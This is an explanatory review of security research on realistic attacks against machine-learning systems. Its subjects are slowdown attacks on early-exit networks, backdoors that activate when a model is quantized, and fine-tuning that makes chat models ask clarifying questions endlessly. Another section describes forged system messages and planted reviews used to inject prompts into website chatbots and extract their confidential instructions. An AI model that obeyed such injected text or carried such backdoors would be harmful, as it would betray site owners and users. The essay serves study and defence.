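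This record doesn't show how the operations connect or how large each layer is, so the team generated every design that could have produced the same sequence. They then discarded those whose layer sizes didn't fit timings measured beforehand on their own copies of the software. For MalConv, a malware detector, they narrowed 20 candidates for its data-processing stage to one. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier found by automated search, they narrowed 180,224 to one. Both reconstructions were exact. The second took 12 hours on an ordinary processor, whereas a comparable search from scratch can take 40,000 GPU hours.

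The attacker in this study had to run code on the victim's machine and have the same version of the library. For the image classifier, the attacker also had to know which layer types the automated search could choose from. The attack recovers the network's design but not its trained weights. Hong and colleagues suggested hiding the pattern with dummy operations or a shuffled order, but the victim would then need extra time or memory for every input. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) uses the same kind of leak to check who owns a network's design.

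### Overthinking and slowdown attacks

An ordinary neural network does the same amount of computation on every input, however easy. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitraș (2018) defined *overthinking* as continuing to compute when the network could already have given the right answer at an earlier layer. To measure it, they attached six small classifiers at different depths of existing image networks, so each network gave a series of provisional answers.

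On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, about 95% of images didn't need the full network. On a harder task with 200 categories, 69% didn't need it. In up to half of a network's mistakes, an earlier classifier had given the right answer and later layers changed it.

Kaya and colleagues let a network stop computing once its confidence in a provisional answer passed a set threshold, since there is no way to tell during deployment whether that answer is right. These early exits cut the average computation by more than half on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. They also weakened a backdoor, because it took effect mostly in the last layers. With early exits, a compromised network correctly classified 84% of the images that contained the trigger, up from 12%.

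But the saving depends on confidence, and an attacker can reduce confidence. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, first tried ordinary adversarial examples and found that they often made multi-exit networks faster. Those attacks produce confident wrong answers, and a confident network stops early. The team's own attack, DeepSloth, aims for uncertainty at every exit. It looks for a small change v to an image x that minimises

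Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u), with no pixel changed by more than 0.03,

where Fᵢ gives the probabilities at exit i, u gives every category the same probability, and L measures the distance between the two. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 is hard to see. No exit is then confident enough to stop, and the image goes through the whole network.

Hong and colleagues scored networks from 0, when no input exits early, to nearly 1, when almost every input exits immediately. DeepSloth reduced one network's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.01. It also ruined the network's accuracy, which might reveal the attack, but a modified version kept accuracy at 81% with a score of 0.02.

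The practical danger is greatest when a small device runs the first part of a network and sends only difficult inputs to the cloud. The team estimated that a round trip to a nearby cloud server takes about 11 milliseconds. Normally the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. On the harder task it sent 67% of images, for an average delay of 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack it sent nearly all the images in both tasks, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds.

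The paper's headline figure is a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in delay, and Kaya's *Research Statement* also gives "up to 5×". The team got these numbers by comparing the victim's delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spent on each image. Compared with the victim's normal delay, the increase was about 22-fold on the easy task and 1.5-fold on the hard one. The attack therefore slows the victim most on tasks where early exits had been saving the most time.

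All these results assume a white-box attacker who can alter images on their way to the network, for example by taking over a camera. Attackers who knew less were less effective. An attacker with a tenth of the training data lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.66, and one with half of the data lowered it to 0.45. An attacker who trained a substitute on a different set of photographs lowered it to 0.63. A single change applied to every image lowered scores by 3% to 21%. A realistic attack would therefore remove part of the saving.

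The usual defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, in which the developer adds attacked inputs with correct labels to the training data. The team tried it with ordinary adversarial examples, DeepSloth examples, and both.

| Training examples | Early-exit score, normal images | Early-exit score under DeepSloth | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under an attack that causes errors |
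|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 10% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 0.61 | 0.33 | 72% | 23% |
| DeepSloth examples | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 14% |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% | 23% |

Adversarial training improved the score from 0.01 to 0.33. But ordinary adversarial training lost some of the saving in computation even without an attack, probably because it makes a network less confident in general. Training on DeepSloth examples kept most of the saving but gave little protection against attacks that cause errors. Combining the two kinds of training didn't give the benefits of both, and every version lost at least 16 points of accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggested watching for users whose inputs fail to exit early unusually often.

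### Models that go wrong when compressed

Quantization saves computation on every input by rounding a network's 32-bit weights to 8 bits or fewer. It had also protected the digit classifier against bit flips. But many people download a trained model and quantize it themselves. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the model's supplier could exploit this.

Rounding changes each weight only slightly, but the supplier can choose each weight's value before rounding. If weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, 0.149 becomes 0.1 and 0.151 becomes 0.2, so two nearly equal weights end up a tenth apart. Across millions of weights, the supplier can make these shifts add up to a large change in the model's behaviour.

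The supplier does this by training the model towards two goals at once. For an attack that simply ruins the quantized model, the training minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ Σᵢ (α − L(Qᵢ(x), y))²,

where f is the full-precision model, Qᵢ is the same model rounded to i bits, and L is the error on an example x with correct label y. The first term keeps the full-precision model accurate. The second pushes the error of each rounded version towards α, which the team set at a high value. The weight λ balances the two.

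On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way was 93.2% accurate at full precision and 10% accurate at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. A clean network lost no accuracy at 8 bits. The attack could also be much harder to notice. The team made a network that failed on a single category after rounding but stayed about 92% accurate on the other nine. They also planted a backdoor that worked 11% of the time at full precision and 99% at 8 bits. Some of these subtler attacks needed coarser rounding. A backdoor in another network worked 31% of the time at 8 bits and 96% at 4 bits.

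The supplier doesn't need to know exactly how the customer will round the weights. Attacks trained against the finer of two common methods, which rounds each filter in a layer separately, also worked with the coarser one, but attacks trained against the coarser method didn't work with the finer one. Methods designed to reduce rounding errors mostly failed to prevent the attacks. Hong and colleagues write in their introduction that one advanced method gives some resilience, but in the test they report, accuracy under that method fell to 9%.

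Adding random noise to the weights left the backdoor intact. Retraining all the layers on a small part of the original training data removed both the backdoor and the loss of accuracy. Retraining only the last layer, as many people do when adapting a model to a new task, did not. The team argued that anyone with the data and computing power to retrain a large model could train their own low-precision model instead. That seems too pessimistic about retraining as a defence, since a short round was enough in their own test. However, customers who use a downloaded model as it is would have no protection.

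The team also tested an attacker who had less control, in *federated learning*, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. With five of 100 participants compromised, the success rate of a backdoor in the 4-bit model rose from 20% to 81%.

### The same weaknesses in language models

The scenario in *Qu-ANTI-zation* has become more common since 2021, as many people now download open language models and quantize them to fit on their own computers. The group's original tests covered only small image classifiers, but other researchers have since developed quantization attacks on open language models.

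*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023), by Hong and three colleagues, concluded that language models with early exits are also vulnerable to slowdown attacks (BERT is an early language model from Google). *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models* (2024), by Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues including Kaya and Dumitraș, found that the effect works differently in text than in images, so DeepSloth's results on images are a poor guide to how much a language model would slow down. The paper also identified circumstances in which the slowdown doesn't occur and proposed what it describes as the first way to reduce it.

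A chatbot's running costs also depend heavily on the length of its conversations. Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026), in *Asking Forever*, studied *turn amplification*, in which a chat model keeps asking for clarification and never finishes the task. They found a pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies clarifying questions, whatever the user's request. An attacker can make a model more prone to ask such questions by fine-tuning it before the victim gets it, as a dishonest supplier would, or by corrupting its parameters in memory while it runs.

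This attack needs neither early exits nor altered inputs, so it could affect far more systems than DeepSloth. Coalson and colleagues found that existing defences gave limited protection. But people would notice a chatbot that never gets to the point much sooner than they would notice a ten-millisecond delay, even if each question seemed reasonable on its own.

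## How the approach spread beyond the group

The group ran nearly all of the attacks described so far on its own copies of other people's systems. Kaya and Suciu also applied the group's focus on real attackers to systems that people already use, often working with colleagues elsewhere. There is much less evidence that researchers with no link to the group have adopted FAIL.

### Malware detectors on users' machines

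A behavioural malware detector classifies a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it opens. Researchers usually train and test these detectors on recordings of programs running in a sandbox. On a customer's computer, a sandbox run would take too long, so the detector has to rely on what the program does on that computer. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much this difference matters in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. Dumitraș co-wrote the paper with researchers from four other universities.

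They used about a million recordings of 26,000 programs, which an antivirus company had collected from customers' Windows computers between January and July 2018. The company's earlier checks had failed to classify any of these programs, so the malicious ones had infected real machines. The team trained three published types of detector on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. They set each detector to flag 1% of harmless programs by mistake, then counted how much malware it caught. These are the approximate results for the best type:

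| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware caught | With the team's improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% | not tested |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | 17% | 22% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49% | 52% |

Simpler checks stop most malware earlier, so less than 83% of all malware gets through, but the result is still bad. The test on users' machines included about 400 malicious programs and 8,100 harmless ones. A detector trained in a sandbox would catch about 70 of the malicious programs and raise about 80 false alarms.

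The earlier checks explain part of the drop, since they leave only the hardest cases. When the team gave a sandbox test a similar mix of programs, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Programs also behave differently on different machines. Much malware stops early if it detects that it is in a sandbox. The detectors therefore learned to treat very short recordings as a sign of malware, which doesn't work on users' machines. Criminals wrote those sandbox checks to hide from analysts and may have known nothing about machine learning, but the checks also made the training data misleading.

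Training on recordings from users' machines helped far more than any of the team's other improvements, but usually only antivirus companies can collect such recordings. The figures come from one company's customers in 2018 and are probably a little too high, because the team averaged the 20 versions of each detector that did best on the test itself.

### Chatbots on public websites

At Santa Barbara, Kaya found that attackers could do more than researchers had assumed. In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and four other Santa Barbara researchers studied 17 plugins that website owners use to install chatbots built on commercial language models. They found these plugins on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024.

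They studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker feeds a language model text that makes it act against its developer's instructions. AI companies try to prevent this by giving each message a role and training the model to give *system* messages, which come from the developer, priority over *user* messages, which come from visitors. This protection fails if a visitor can write a system message.

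Visitors could forge messages on eight of the plugins, which about 8,000 of the sites used. The visitor's browser sent the whole conversation back with every new question, and the plugin didn't check whether anyone had changed it. A visitor could therefore add messages that seemed to come from the chatbot (the *assistant* role) and, on seven of the eight plugins, system messages, which seemed to come from the developer. The team tried this on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. They got the chatbot's confidential instructions 1% of the time when they simply asked for them and 56% of the time when they used a forged system message.

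They then built their own chatbot, a sales agent for water bottles, and tried to make it write computer code. Criminals might do this to get free use of a model the website's owner pays for. The team tested 11 models ten times each, though only the five from OpenAI accepted extra system messages.

| Chatbot's instructions | Success with a user message | With a forged assistant message | With a forged system message (OpenAI only) |
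|---|---|---|---|
| No strict limits | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Stay on topic | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Stay on topic and never write code | 0% | 15% | 24% |

Stricter instructions helped here, but they didn't protect the tools that some chatbots can use. In another test, the attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link to a company's whole staff. Ordinary user messages succeeded in more than a third of trials, however strict the instructions were. Overall, Kaya and colleagues report that forged messages made attacks three to eight times as successful.

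They found a smaller effect, up to fivefold, for a different attack. Fifteen of the plugins could copy a website's text into the chatbot's context, including reviews that anybody can post. An attacker can hide instructions in a review, and seven plugins passed such text to the model as a system message. The team didn't plant any reviews on real sites. They did find that on 13 of 100 randomly chosen shopping sites, the chatbot already repeated details from customers' reviews. (Kaya's research statement gives the fivefold figure for forged messages, but in the paper it belongs to this attack.)

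The team told the makers of the eight plugins about the forgery flaw in October 2024. By December the maker of the most popular one had moved its handling of conversations to a server, which fixed the flaw on thousands of websites, about half of those affected. That fix is the most concrete practical result of any of the studies described here. The second most popular plugin logs a warning but still accepts forged messages, because some of its features rely on editing earlier messages. The other six makers had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared, and neither of the two biggest had addressed malicious reviews.

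In the talk abstract *Beyond the Lab*, Kaya (2026) attributed both the chatbot problem and a problem in malware detection to defences that rest on assumptions that prove false in use. In malware detection, developers assume that every program has one correct label, but organisations differ in what they will tolerate.

Kaya, a former member of the group, took its methods elsewhere and led both the malware study and the chatbot study. The two studies are good evidence that the methods work on new problems, but not that outsiders have adopted them.

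### Predicting which flaws attackers will exploit

Suciu's work has reached practitioners by a different path. Companies can't patch every software flaw at once, so they need to know which to patch first. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that somebody will develop a working exploit for a flaw. It does not predict whether criminals will use that exploit, which also depends on factors such as how quickly people install patches.

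The estimate changes as people publish more about a flaw. Some of the best evidence is proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw but doesn't do everything an attacker would want. Often it just crashes a program. Earlier researchers had mostly recorded whether such code existed, but Suciu and colleagues also analysed what it contained and how complex it was.

They tested the method on 103,137 flaws. Thirty days after disclosure, it could find 60% of the flaws that got working exploits, and 86% of the flaws it flagged did get one. When the next best method found the same share, 49% of the flaws it flagged were ones that got exploits. That method was the group's own earlier classifier, which it had designed to predict real attacks from Twitter posts and retrained for this task.

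The training labels were a problem, because a flaw with no known exploit may simply not have one *yet*. Suciu and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty for predicting an exploit where the label says there is none. For such a flaw, the penalty is

−log(1 − (1 − q)p),

where p is the predicted probability of an exploit and q is the estimated chance that a flaw of this kind has an exploit that the label misses. If p is 0.9, the penalty is 2.30 when q is 0 but only 0.09 when q is 0.9. To test this, the team hid every exploit for one common type of web flaw during training. Precision at 80% coverage fell from 83% to 58%, and the correction brought it back up to 75%. The 86% result doesn't use the correction.

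One of the paper's examples is less impressive than it looks. In December 2020 the security company FireEye listed 16 flaws that needed urgent patching, after thieves stole exploits for them. The day before, the method ranked 15 of these above an average of 96% of the unexploited flaws disclosed around the same time. But by then evidence of exploits had emerged for at least 11 of them. On the day each flaw was disclosed, the method's average was only 69%, compared with 64% for an early version of another system, EPSS.

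### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is much more widely used. It estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free. Suciu didn't start EPSS, but was the third of five authors on *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which describes version 3.

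The researchers tested EPSS on attacks recorded in December 2022. A company that patched every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 0.36 would have patched 3.5% of all published flaws. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of those flaws within 30 days, and the patches would have covered 67.8% of all the flaws attacked in that period. Companies more often rely on CVSS, the standard score for how severe a flaw is. Patching everything that CVSS rates as high or critical would have covered 82% of the attacked flaws, but it would have meant patching 58% of all published flaws. With EPSS, a company could have reached the same coverage by patching 7.3%.

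The EPSS paper also cites the FAIL paper, on the risk of attackers manipulating EPSS scores by posting on Twitter and GitHub, two of its sources. Jacobs and colleagues argue that using many separate sources reduces an attacker's influence. They had no evidence of such attacks and left the question for later. It deserves a proper test, because published exploit code affected the scores more than any other category of information, and anyone can publish code on GitHub.

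GitHub (2024) added EPSS scores to its public database of security flaws. Empirical Security now trains and runs the model. According to the company's announcement, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 was due on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. The company reports that version 5 reached 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4, on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. It also calls EPSS one of the most widely deployed models of its kind. It's unclear how much of Suciu's work remains in the model after two more versions.

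CERT/CC (2022), a centre for handling software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, published a detailed criticism of version 2. The writer belonged to the EPSS group and had co-written a rival scheme, so was well informed but not neutral. The writer complained that most members of the group couldn't see the code or the data, and that "exploited" meant only that a network monitoring system from one of two suppliers had recognised an attack. Such systems had signatures for only about 10% of catalogued flaws, so the rest could never count as exploited. The scores might therefore suit an ordinary office but not a hospital or a factory.

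Version 3 drew on four suppliers of attack data, but Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged that it still missed attacks without signatures and many attacks on industrial and medical equipment. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST still doesn't share the data, the model or the code. *FORGE* (2026) cites research that found EPSS scores were often low or missing when serious flaws entered the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CERT/CC had noticed a similar mismatch and suggested that attackers may use different methods against government agencies than against the companies whose networks supply the data, so the mismatch need not mean that the scores are wrong.

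### Use of FAIL by other researchers

The best evidence that outsiders have adopted FAIL would be a paper in which unconnected researchers describe or test attackers along its four dimensions and credit the scheme. A citation alone doesn't show adoption. Jacobs and colleagues, for example, cite the FAIL paper only to support a point about manipulation, and Suciu co-wrote both papers.

The closest match is a table in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), which rates attackers by their knowledge of the features, the model and the training data, and separately by their control over features and labels. This covers all four of FAIL's dimensions and adds labels. The resemblance suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it. Anyone who attacks malware detectors has a reason to separate the features an attacker knows from those they can change, because a careless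 change can stop the malware from working. The paper also explains its choice of attacker by contrast with a different scheme, from an earlier backdoor study called BadNets.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) has more in common with StingRay's idea of an attacker than with FAIL's dimensions. Its attacker is a criminal who poisons a malware detector to protect only their own malware, while the detector still catches everyone else's. The criminal relies on antivirus companies collecting new samples for retraining, and doesn't need to know the detector's design or training data.

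*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) addressed the same problem as the FAIL paper at about the same time. Suciu and colleagues had varied what the attacker knows and controls, while Demontis and colleagues wrote their own formal definition of transferability and explained it by the target model's vulnerability and the complexity of the attacker's substitute model. The two approaches complement each other well, but this looks like parallel work.

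Suciu and colleagues pointed to a predecessor of FAIL, an evasion attack that took coarse account of what the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the training data. FAIL added leverage and a more systematic way to test all four dimensions. A later paper that describes attackers only by their knowledge may therefore have taken this approach from the earlier work, or from no particular source, rather than from FAIL.

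FAIL was one of several efforts to make research more realistic. Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. In malware detection, as Kaya and colleagues acknowledge, others had already shown that many published results were inflated because researchers had split their training and test programs in ways that would be impossible in practice. FAIL's effect on outsiders' threat models is plausible but unproven.

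### Realistic and worst-case attackers

There is a good argument for starting from the worst case instead. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows everything about a system except its secret key. A realistic threat model is partly a guess about what attackers know, and that guess can easily be wrong. Website owners might have expected their chatbots' instructions to stay confidential, but in the chatbot study Kaya and colleagues extracted them from 219 of the 300 chatbots they tried.

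Researchers can also misjudge what attackers can do. Earlier work on prompt injection assumed that websites' chatbots were securely built, and Kaya argues that this led people to underestimate the danger. Researchers who assumed the worst would have considered forged messages from the start.

But white-box tests don't necessarily cover the worst case, because they typically limit the attacker to changes the researcher has allowed, such as small changes to an image's pixels. A website visitor can forge a system message, and a criminal can write malware that stops running in a sandbox, without knowing anything about the model's weights. Researchers found these weaknesses by examining how people use the systems, and giving the attacker more knowledge of the model would not have revealed them.

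White-box tests also can't measure protections that rely on secrecy, such as hiding Drebin's features. But tests with attackers who know less don't show how long a secret is likely to last, which a company also needs to know.

Someone who publishes a defence for others to rely on should test it against an attacker with full knowledge, since they can't predict who will attack it or what will leak. A company protecting a particular system should also look for things that attackers can change but shouldn't be able to. The maker of the most popular plugin moved conversations to a server, which stopped even attackers who knew everything about the model from forging messages.
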